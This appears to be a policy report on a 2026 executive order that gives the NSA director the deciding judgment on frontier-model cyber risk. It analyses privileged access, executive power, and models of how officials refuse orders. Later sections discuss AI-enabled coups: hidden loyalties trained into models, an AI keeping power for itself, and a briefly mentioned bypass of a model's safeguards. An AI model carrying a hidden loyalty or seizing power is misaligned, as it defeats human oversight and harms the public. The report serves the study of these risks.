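# Would putting security agencies in charge of AI oversight expand executive and surveillance power?

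## What it means for a security agency to lead AI oversight

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer questions and, increasingly, find ways to break into computers. Several large US developers let government testers examine some of these models before public release. A political fight began in 2026 over who should do this testing and on whose authority. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which leaves a central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes, listens to foreign communications and hacks foreign networks. Critics expect this to give the president and the intelligence agencies more power, including to watch Americans. Defenders reply that no other agency understands hacking so well, that civilian agencies also give in to pressure,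 or that intelligence agencies would get the models anyway.

Overseeing a frontier model means testing it, setting the level of ability at which officials start to worry, and deciding or influencing when the developer releases it and to whom. The June order concerns hacking ability. To measure it, testers give the model tasks such as finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and they record how often it succeeds. A fixed set of such tasks with a scoring method is called a benchmark. Someone must then choose the score at which a model counts as dangerous. They must also decide whether a high score leads to nothing, a delay, or a limited release to banks, utilities and software makers so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

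Several agencies can share AI oversight. In this report, the lead agency is the one that makes the deciding judgment while the others advise. Security agencies are defence and intelligence bodies, and every other part of the government counts as civilian. The secretary of commerce answers to the president just as the secretary of defense does, so a civilian agency is not necessarily independent.

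### The agencies that could do it

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025. Its hackers break into foreign networks and its cybersecurity directorate defends American ones, so the agency has its own reasons to want a model that finds software flaws. By August 2026, a top official was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

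The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities protect theirs. Its mission makes it the natural civilian counterpart to the NSA, but the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office. The NSA has not had cuts on that scale, though it lost leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

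The Treasury knows the banking system's security problems, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed the White House hard to act on AI hacking. Under the June order, the department also runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risks for the whole government.

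The Commerce Department has a small unit for testing AI models. It opened in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence* explains. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads what NIST's page on the centre calls "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

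Commerce's AI testers have always worked with other agencies. The taskforce NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* included experts from the Defense Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the NSA, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The choice of a lead therefore determined which agency would direct the joint work, not whether security agencies would take part.

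CAISI is institutionally weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lasted days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. No statute sets out the centre's duties, as Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so an administration can shrink or move them without asking Congress.

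### How the NSA got the decision

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. The company delayed general release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations that work on cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. By May the NSA was testing the model for both defence and offence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that NSA officials wanted Mythos to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and that tests were under way to see whether it could break into highly protected foreign networks. All of this began without an executive order, so any estimate of what the June order added must use it as the baseline.

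In early May the Commerce Department appeared to be leading AI oversight when it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp turn for an administration that had preferred speed. CAISI then removed the announcement from its website, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Meanwhile, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies.

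Commerce officials fought the plan. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, they argued that companies hand over their models by choice and would stop if intelligence agencies made the request, and that other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon. One person close to the dispute described it to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku of *The Washington Post* as a "knife fight".

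The fight did not follow party lines. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny the intelligence agencies early access to the best hacking models, quoted in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Himes also wanted a role for Commerce. He defended the agencies' access to models, which is different from putting them in charge of oversight, and much of the argument in May conflated the two.

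Trump was due to sign a first version of the order that month but called it off hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) traces the reversal to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly told the president that the companies were already cooperating, partly through CAISI's testing agreements, and that the order might slow them down. The draft had given the government 90 days with a model before release. The version of 2 June gave it 30, and Sacks publicly welcomed the change. The new version also dropped the evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but it gave the deciding judgment to the NSA rather than to Commerce.

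### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up a system: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA director, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the CISA director. They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce secretary acting through the head of NIST. The Commerce Department, which already ran a testing centre, therefore had an advisory role.

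Their first task, in subsection (a), is to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers learn the results "as appropriate". "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War, but not Commerce or the Treasury.

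The drafting is loose, and readers have taken "such a determination" in different ways. Grammatically, it most naturally refers to the choice of threshold. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, takes it to mean the decision on whether a particular model qualifies, and most commentary has followed that reading. According to Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers. These readings would give the director different powers. Setting a threshold is like writing a rule, which the director would revise occasionally. Designating models means judging one company's product at a time, and control over the results would also give the director a say in what the company learns about that judgment.

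Whichever reading is right, the NSA's lead covers only hacking ability. Section 3 does not cover biological or chemical risks. The NSA also does not clearly lead the rest of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and for pre-release access, but lists the Treasury first for the framework under which companies disclose their models. The White House settled that framework in August but has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it divides the review itself among various officials instead of giving it to a single agency. The NSA director decides which models fall inside the system, but other officials share responsibility for what happens to them there, so it is too strong to say that the NSA is in charge of AI.

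Under the framework in subsection (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also choose those partners with the government, so that organisations running critical infrastructure get the model early. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and "use". The condition on use could cover what officials may do with a model while they have it, but the order sets no such limits.

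The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners' head start can last. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a Just Security article on the administration's methods of governing, concludes that a developer and the government could therefore keep a model within a small circle for as long as both liked. The order also leaves open who can be a trusted partner and whether the government's access ends after the 30 days.

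Subsection (c) rules out any reading of the section that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump gave up little by including it. As Just Security notes, the order invokes no statute, and without one the courts would almost certainly have struck down a licensing scheme. Under a clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A company that disagrees with the NSA's judgment has little recourse, because the standard is secret, the order sets no deadline for an answer, and there is no appeal.

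### How voluntary the system is

Handing over a model is voluntary, but being labelled a covered frontier model is not, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out on the day of the signing. The label may have effects of its own, since Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls.

Companies also had new reasons to agree. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, as Stratfor reported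 in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Trump had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement 24 days earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes de facto licensing.

Still, a developer that declines to share its model with the government breaks no law, and the Congressional Research Service worries that major developers could stay out and the government would never see the most important models. Participation is voluntary, but refusing may have consequences, and the officials in office at the time decide what they are. A licensing law would bind companies more tightly, but it would normally also bind officials through published criteria and a right of appeal, which the June order lacks.

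The division of labour has kept shifting since June. On 4 October Trump named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's engagement with AI, as Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's technology policy director and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The intelligence chief, whom Commerce had kept away from model testing in May, now coordinates AI policy across the government, while Commerce stands to lose senior staff from its own testing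 agency.

### The case for a security lead

There are good reasons to want the NSA in this position. Judging whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes people who break into networks for a living, and Himes had the agency in mind when he spoke of the government's "real computational brains". NSA staff hold security clearances, so they can test a model against weaknesses and attack methods that the government keeps secret, which a centre limited to unclassified evaluations cannot do. Secrecy also protects the test, because a published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry American defenders most and let developers tune models to score just under the threshold. If the NSA finds a dangerous ability, it can directly warn the people who guard military networks. The alternatives are also short of resources, since CISA has lost a third of its staff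 and CAISI runs on $10 million a year.

### The argument against it, in six premises

Critics of putting a security agency in charge can accept nearly all of that, but they still conclude that it would expand the president's power and the reach of surveillance. Their argument has six premises.

1. The overseer gains privileged access. An agency that tests models before release uses them earlier than others do, and perhaps with fewer restrictions or in greater depth. Section 3 offers up to 30 days. The doubt is how much that adds, when the NSA was already testing Mythos in May.

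2. Access can become executive power. A month with a strong model is not power in itself, so the premise needs a route from one to the other. Officials might put the model to work in their own operations, or they might use their say over trusted partners to reward friendly companies and shut out the rest, which is the danger that concerns Just Security.

3. The security setting weakens the checks on the executive. Congress, judges, reporters and the companies themselves can contest a decision only if they know the grounds for it, and here the benchmark is classified. Secret programmes do have overseers of their own, such as the intelligence committees in Congress, so the premise depends on how well those bodies can follow a technical judgment about AI.

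4. Security agencies can turn the tools on citizens. The NSA's mission is foreign intelligence, and American law restricts what it may do with Americans' communications. The premise holds if those restrictions have gaps, or if agencies have crossed them before, and it grows stronger if frontier models make it cheap to search through data that nobody had the staff to read.

5. An overseer that also buys AI judges badly. The Defense Department and the NSA want the very abilities that they are supposed to be wary of, and three days after the June order a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the security agencies to get the most advanced models into wide use. The bias could run either way: leniency towards a favoured supplier, or harshness towards a company that refuses the department's terms.

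6. A civilian lead would carry less of these risks. This is a comparison, and it has to hold for an actual agency with an actual budget, under the same president.

The claim that surveillance of citizens would expand depends on the premises about access and domestic use, and weak checks make it more likely. The claim that presidential power would grow depends on access, some way of turning that access into power, and weak checks. The premise about buyers mostly concerns the quality of the judgments, and critics could drop it and keep the rest. The comparison with a civilian lead is essential to their case. If Commerce would gain the same access and yield to the same White House, the other five premises would be objections to government oversight of frontier models in general and would have little to do with the choice of the NSA.

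## What privileged access an overseer gains

On 27 August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wants "access to all the models". He seemed to concede the critics' first premise, that an overseer gains privileged access. But DiMolfetta, who reported the remark, noted that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any of them had let the agency use an unreleased model. Testing the premise requires knowing what kind of access the agency gets and whether it gets that access because of its part in oversight.

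### Five grades of access

The most limited grade of access is to a hosted model, which the developer keeps on computers it controls. Officials send the model questions, files or tasks over a network, as any paying customer does. The developer can usually log what they ask, block some of it and close the account. Officials often gain no privileged access this way. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July, and federal customers got them in August through a government-approved version of its business service.

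An AI model is more useful to a hacker with its refusals removed. Developers train public models to decline requests such as writing an attack on a particular program, and they add filters that catch many of the requests that get through. Testers have a good reason to want these safeguards removed, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it keeps refusing. Officials who have a version without the safeguards can do things that the public cannot do with a model of the same generation. For instance, Anthropic's Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of its Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Curry (2026) reported in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that Anthropic held back some of the hacking abilities of another model, Opus 4.7, when it released that model a few days after announcing Mythos.

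If the agency has the weights on its own machines, the developer cannot see the requests or switch the model off. The agency's staff can also retrain the model on their own data, including to remove its refusals. In intermediate arrangements, the model runs in a classified data centre while the developer or a cloud company still controls the model's files.

Anyone can already get this level of access to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is building systems that can switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer told Axios that this could include an open-source model made in China (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). The best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*.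 So an agency that no American developer would deal with could still run a fairly recent model without refusals or outside monitoring. Privileged access to closed models adds the last few months of progress, which may matter a great deal for hacking and much less for tasks such as sorting documents.

Early access means using a model before others can. It can be combined with any other level of access, but a month of querying a hosted model that still refuses some requests is far less useful than a month with the weights. Executive Order 14409 does not specify which level of access the government gets.

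The last grade of access is a say over who else gets the model, which officials can have without using the model themselves. They can decide which banks, software makers or foreign governments get a new model early and which must wait.

### How far ahead 30 days puts an overseer

If a developer releases a new model every 120 days and the overseer gets each one 30 days early, the overseer has a newer model than everyone else for 30 days in every 120, or a quarter of the time. With early access of *w* days and a release every *T* days, the overseer is ahead for *w*/*T* of the time. Once *w* is as long as *T*, the overseer is always ahead.

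Some industry officials pushed to cut the 90-day window in the May draft to 14 days, but the order Trump signed set it at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The window closes when the trusted partners get the model, so any time they have it before the public adds to the overseer's lead over the public. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and 12 days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

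| Early window | Release every | Share of time ahead of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 120 days | 12% |
| 30 days | 120 days | 25% |
| 30 days, then 12 for partners only | 120 days | 35% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 120 days | 75% |

The value of the lead depends on how fast models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, tracks hacking ability by "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether that was a one-time jump.

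At 4.7 months per doubling, 120 days of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 1.8. The overseer in the example would therefore have a model that can complete hacking tasks nearly twice as long as the public's model can, but only for a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it would have no advantage. At eight months per doubling, the factor is about 1.4. This advantage is limited, but it gives the agency a month to find flaws before the people who would fix them have the same tool.

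An overseer's lead over the public can grow a lot if developers keep their strongest models internal. Suppose the developer still finishes a model every 120 days but uses it in-house for 90 days before release. An overseer that sees each model only in the last 30 days before release is ahead of the public for a quarter of the time, and the developer is ahead of both for half the time. An overseer that gets each model on completion is ahead of the public for three quarters of the time. If in-house use lasts 180 days, that overseer is always ahead, by two models half the time and by one model the other half. If the developer stops releasing models, the lead grows by about three models a year.

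The June order alone does not create these longer leads. Its 30 days count back from a planned release to trusted partners, so they never apply to a model the developer doesn't plan to release. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and answering would presumably take some testing, but no rule requires the developer to ask. An overseer would need a law, or enough leverage to make companies offer their internal models, to see those models routinely. DiMolfetta took Kosiba's "all the models" to mean those on the commercial market, which would leave internal models out.

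### What the NSA has done with Mythos

The best evidence of what a security agency does with early access is the NSA's work with Mythos, although almost all of it comes from unnamed officials. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations but publicly named only 12. *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an Axios report, cites a source who said the NSA was among the others, despite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. According to officials whose account Curry relayed, the NSA tried the model on Microsoft software and compared it with the agency's other tools for finding flaws, and its speed impressed the testers.

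About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA by early June, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. They were there to help staff use Mythos and customise it for "specialized applications". This gives the NSA deeper access than a login alone would, since the engineers know how to get the most out of the model and can adapt it to tasks the company never planned for. Section 3 of the June order does not provide for anything like this.

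It is less clear whether the NSA has used Mythos in real attacks. The newspaper's sources expected it to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) called the scope of operational use unconfirmed. In August, officials described the work as "experimental" in a *New York Times* article, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), and said the agency was examining networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran for weaknesses. Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network is an early step in breaking into it, so the word "experimental" may not mean much. None of these accounts describes the NSA using Mythos on people in the United States.

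Second-hand accounts of this work can be badly wrong. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our" classified systems within hours. A US official then told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

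Soon afterwards the NSA lost some of its access. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users of both models, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5.

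One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still keep earlier versions under prior arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. On 1 July Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported that the Commerce Department had given permission to bring both models back.

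The analysts got their notice only 17 days after the June order made the NSA's director the judge of which models need review, so the new role did not protect the agency's own access. The restriction came from another department of the same government, not from a company defying the agency. The episode shows how easily hosted access can be lost, and it gives the NSA a reason to want the weights. Trump had already pushed the agencies in that direction on 5 June, when he told them in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. Holding the weights is the surest way to meet that demand.

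### Access without the lead

Those who doubt that the lead role matters can point out that the NSA did not get Mythos through it. The agency was using the model by 21 April, six weeks before Trump signed the order. According to the official who corrected Warner's account, the NSA's red teams got their authority to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme for cyber defence. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the White House was also negotiating wider government use in mid-April.

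No agency had a lead role at that point, and a mandate to defend computer networks did not guarantee access. The Commerce Department's testing centre reportedly had Mythos, while CISA did not, even though Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's abilities. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA was the reason (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic decided who got access, and it was easy to choose an agency with skilled hackers and obvious uses for the model.

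The NSA's lead over the public was also longer than the 30 days in the order. The NSA had the Mythos preview by 21 April, and Small Wars Journal still described Mythos as closed to the public on 5 June, so the lead lasted at least 45 days. But about 40 other organisations also had early access at first, and later some 150 did.

Intelligence agencies can get access to an AI model even when a civilian body leads the testing and publishes its findings, as in Britain. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. The institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It has also written with the National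 Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, about how defenders can use frontier models. The British agencies have not described their terms of access, so they might be allowed only to test the model, or they might have much the same freedom as the NSA.

Agencies can also get AI models through ordinary purchasing. In NSPM-11 Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their workforce. The White House evidently believed that most national security staff were behind the public. To show how quickly the department moves, a Pentagon official told the *New York Times* that it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of commercial release. That is fast for a ministry of defence, but the department still got the model after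 everyone else. Privileged access, where security agencies have it, seems to belong to small teams of hackers and testers, while most of their colleagues wait for procurement.

So the objection is right that the NSA would probably have strong models whoever led the testing. Recent history counts against critics who say the lead role gives the agency access it would otherwise lack. They have a stronger argument that the role makes this access wider and earlier and gives officials more power over companies.

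### What the lead adds

A partner programme covers one developer's model, and the developer can choose different partners next time. Under the June order, the government has a standing arrangement with every developer that takes part. Suppose that three developers each release a model every 120 days, spaced 40 days apart, with each release stronger than the last. An overseer with a 30-day window at all three would have a stronger model than the public for 90 days in every 120, compared with 30 days if it had early access at only one. The NSA's role may let it see still more models, including those that turn out not to qualify as classified, because someone with a clearance has to run the tests that decide whether a model passes the classified threshold.

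The review may also be expanding beyond hacking. In early August, officials told executives from the largest developers that the government would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Open-weight models are exempt, but the NSA would gain no privileged access by reviewing them, since anyone can download them.

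The order does change the timing of access. In Project Glasswing the NSA was one partner among many and, as far as anyone has reported, had no general priority over the rest. Section 3 gives the government access up to 30 days before the other trusted partners, including the software makers who would repair the flaws that a new model finds. But it grants this access to "the Federal Government", and the order does not specify which agencies can use the model during those days. The NSA might have it alone or share it with the Treasury, CISA and Commerce.

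Bargaining power is harder to measure. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the framework's design pushes developers to take part. A developer must engage with the government to find out whether its model qualifies, and taking part becomes a commercial advantage because officials help choose the trusted partners. Reddy acknowledges that a lab might decline and gamble that the government will not escalate, but thinks this unlikely after the measures against Anthropic.

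That argument is convincing about the government as a whole but weaker about the NSA. The Commerce and Defense Departments, not the NSA, took the measures against Anthropic. The NSA director's own power is to label a model a "covered frontier model", which might lead another department to act but does not by itself stop a release. Still, a company dealing with the NSA knows that Commerce and Defense can see the agency's decisions. That knowledge would help the NSA if it asked for deeper access than the order describes, even if it made no threats.

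The largest change may be influence over who else gets access to a model. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview itself. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared its list of preview partners with the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, in The Information, reported that by September places among the trusted partners were highly sought after and companies were confused about how the programme worked. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly admit one political party's national committee and exclude the other's. No one has reported that happening, and the order does not assign the choice of partners specifically to the NSA.

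Much of this access has not been put into practice. Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had handed over a model through it. The unpublished framework would determine what level of access the government gets and whether testers may share a model with colleagues who run operations.

The framework could also affect British access. In mid-October, Conner listed among the open questions whether it stops developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute and the British agencies that rely on it for access would have to wait for American officials before testing a model like Mythos. The NSA director's decision on what counts as a covered frontier model would then help determine what an allied intelligence service can use.

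## How access to AI could become executive power

The critics' second premise is that access to AI can become executive power. The main reason is that if AI does work that now takes many government employees, officials need the cooperation of fewer people who could resist them.

### Why orders need many hands

A president depends on other people to carry out orders. A plan to arrest political opponents, for example, needs analysts to find them, lawyers to draft the papers, officers to make the arrests and clerks to keep the records. Any of these people can refuse, resign, work slowly or call a reporter. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that practical limits like these have always constrained presidents more than the Constitution has. The lecture quotes Harry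 Truman's prediction of what would happen when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders as president: "And nothing will happen. Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army."

Governments depend on the army and the police in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, argues that a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. It also has to worry about mass unrest. The paper warns that automated surveillance and autonomous military units would weaken both limits, since the government would need fewer soldiers and could stop protests before they grew.

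### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs *n* people to carry it out, each of them independently refuses or leaks with probability *p*, and one refusal or leak is enough to stop it. The chance that the order goes through is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, an order that needs 1,000 people goes through about once in 23,000 attempts, while an order that needs 50 people goes through about 60% of the time. If AI did the work of the other 950, the order would go from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to succeed, even though each remaining person was as likely to refuse or leak as before.

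| People needed | Each refuses 0.1% of the time | Each refuses 1% of the time | Each refuses 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 50 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |

Staff reductions on this scale already happen in some kinds of work. Rozenshtein says that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, 20 people can do what used to take 2,000. If each person had a 1% chance of refusing an order, that reduction would raise the chance of the order going through from about two in a billion to 82%. But Maven's analysts do ordinary military work, and few will ever get an order they would want to refuse.

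The independence assumption makes the original check look much stronger than it is, because people in the same office hear the same justification, fear the same boss and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time everyone obeys, and the other half each person independently refuses with probability 2%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but now an order that needs 1,000 people goes through 50% of the time, and one that needs 50 people goes through 68% of the time. Replacing 950 people still helps the ruler, but far less than it would if refusals were independent. Correlation can also help resisters, as when one public resignation makes the next one easier.

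It also matters how many people it takes to stop the order. One leak to a newspaper may be enough, but a supervisor can usually replace one person who refuses. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing and the order fails only when at least ten refuse, an order that needs 1,000 people goes through about 46% of the time, and one that needs 50 people almost always does. A large staff makes both a leak and enough refusals to stop the order more likely.

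The check is weaker still in intelligence agencies, where staff often see only part of an operation. Someone who would refuse to spy on a senator may not realise that their work serves that purpose. A ruler who needs 50 people can also choose them more carefully than one who needs 1,000. If each of the 50 refuses 0.1% of the time, the order goes through 95% of the time.

Some would say this friction isn't worth protecting, because an official who can stall an illegal order can also stall a lawful one, and voters elected the president, not the official. Rozenshtein considers a version of this argument, drawn from the Supreme Court's reasoning that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation, and rejects it. He thinks professional independence and dissent inside the government may be what prevents tyranny. The arithmetic can't settle that dispute, because *p* includes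 both refusals on principle and plain obstruction. But losing the friction is worse for secret illegal orders, which matter most here, because a leak can often stop them and usually doesn't stop a lawful order.

### The coup argument

Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, took this reasoning to its extreme in a 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and the report argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove that need. It identifies three conditions that would raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then deploy. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI whose abilities, such as hacking or military planning, nobody else could match. The last condition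 is the relevant one for an overseer with early access.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report on models that companies use only internally, similarly argues that AI could make a coup easier to hide. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, who leave paper trails, while a small group with highly advanced AI could plan and carry out much of the work itself. The scenario assumes AI that exceeds the best human experts at tasks such as political persuasion, military command and hacking. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. It considers it fairly likely that AI will replace human workers and that feedback loops in AI development will give some groups a big lead.

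In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf, without enough people to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, it could keep the power. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous for everyone else.

Nobody has come close to an AI-enabled coup, and the argument that one could happen does not depend on which agency a country chooses to test AI. The argument is relevant here because of a slower version, in which a government automates one function after another for ordinary reasons and loses the people who might have objected.

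### An AI that stands in for the president

Rozenshtein's lecture is mostly about this slower version and describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four extend what a president can do: declare emergencies more often because AI makes attacks more frequent, enforce every law against everyone, flood the public with personalised messages, and run military operations too fast and too secretly for Congress to follow. The fifth tightens the president's control over the executive branch itself.

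To get that control, the White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts until it could predict what the president would want on almost any question. Agencies would then run their memos and draft rules through it. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, by Rozenshtein's estimate, and leaves the rest to officials. The model could supply a presidential position on a wetlands permit or an organic food label that the president had never heard of. Staff would occasionally check a few answers with the president to keep the model accurate. Officials could still disagree, but they would have to do it openly, against a recorded instruction. DiNapoli (2026) warned in *Lawfare* that such a model, centred on the Oval Office, could also change how the government keeps records.

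There is some precedent. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an emailed offer of deferred resignation. It then used AI to judge from their weekly reports whether their jobs were essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same tools could sort messages for loyalty or dissent, though he does not say that DOGE did this.

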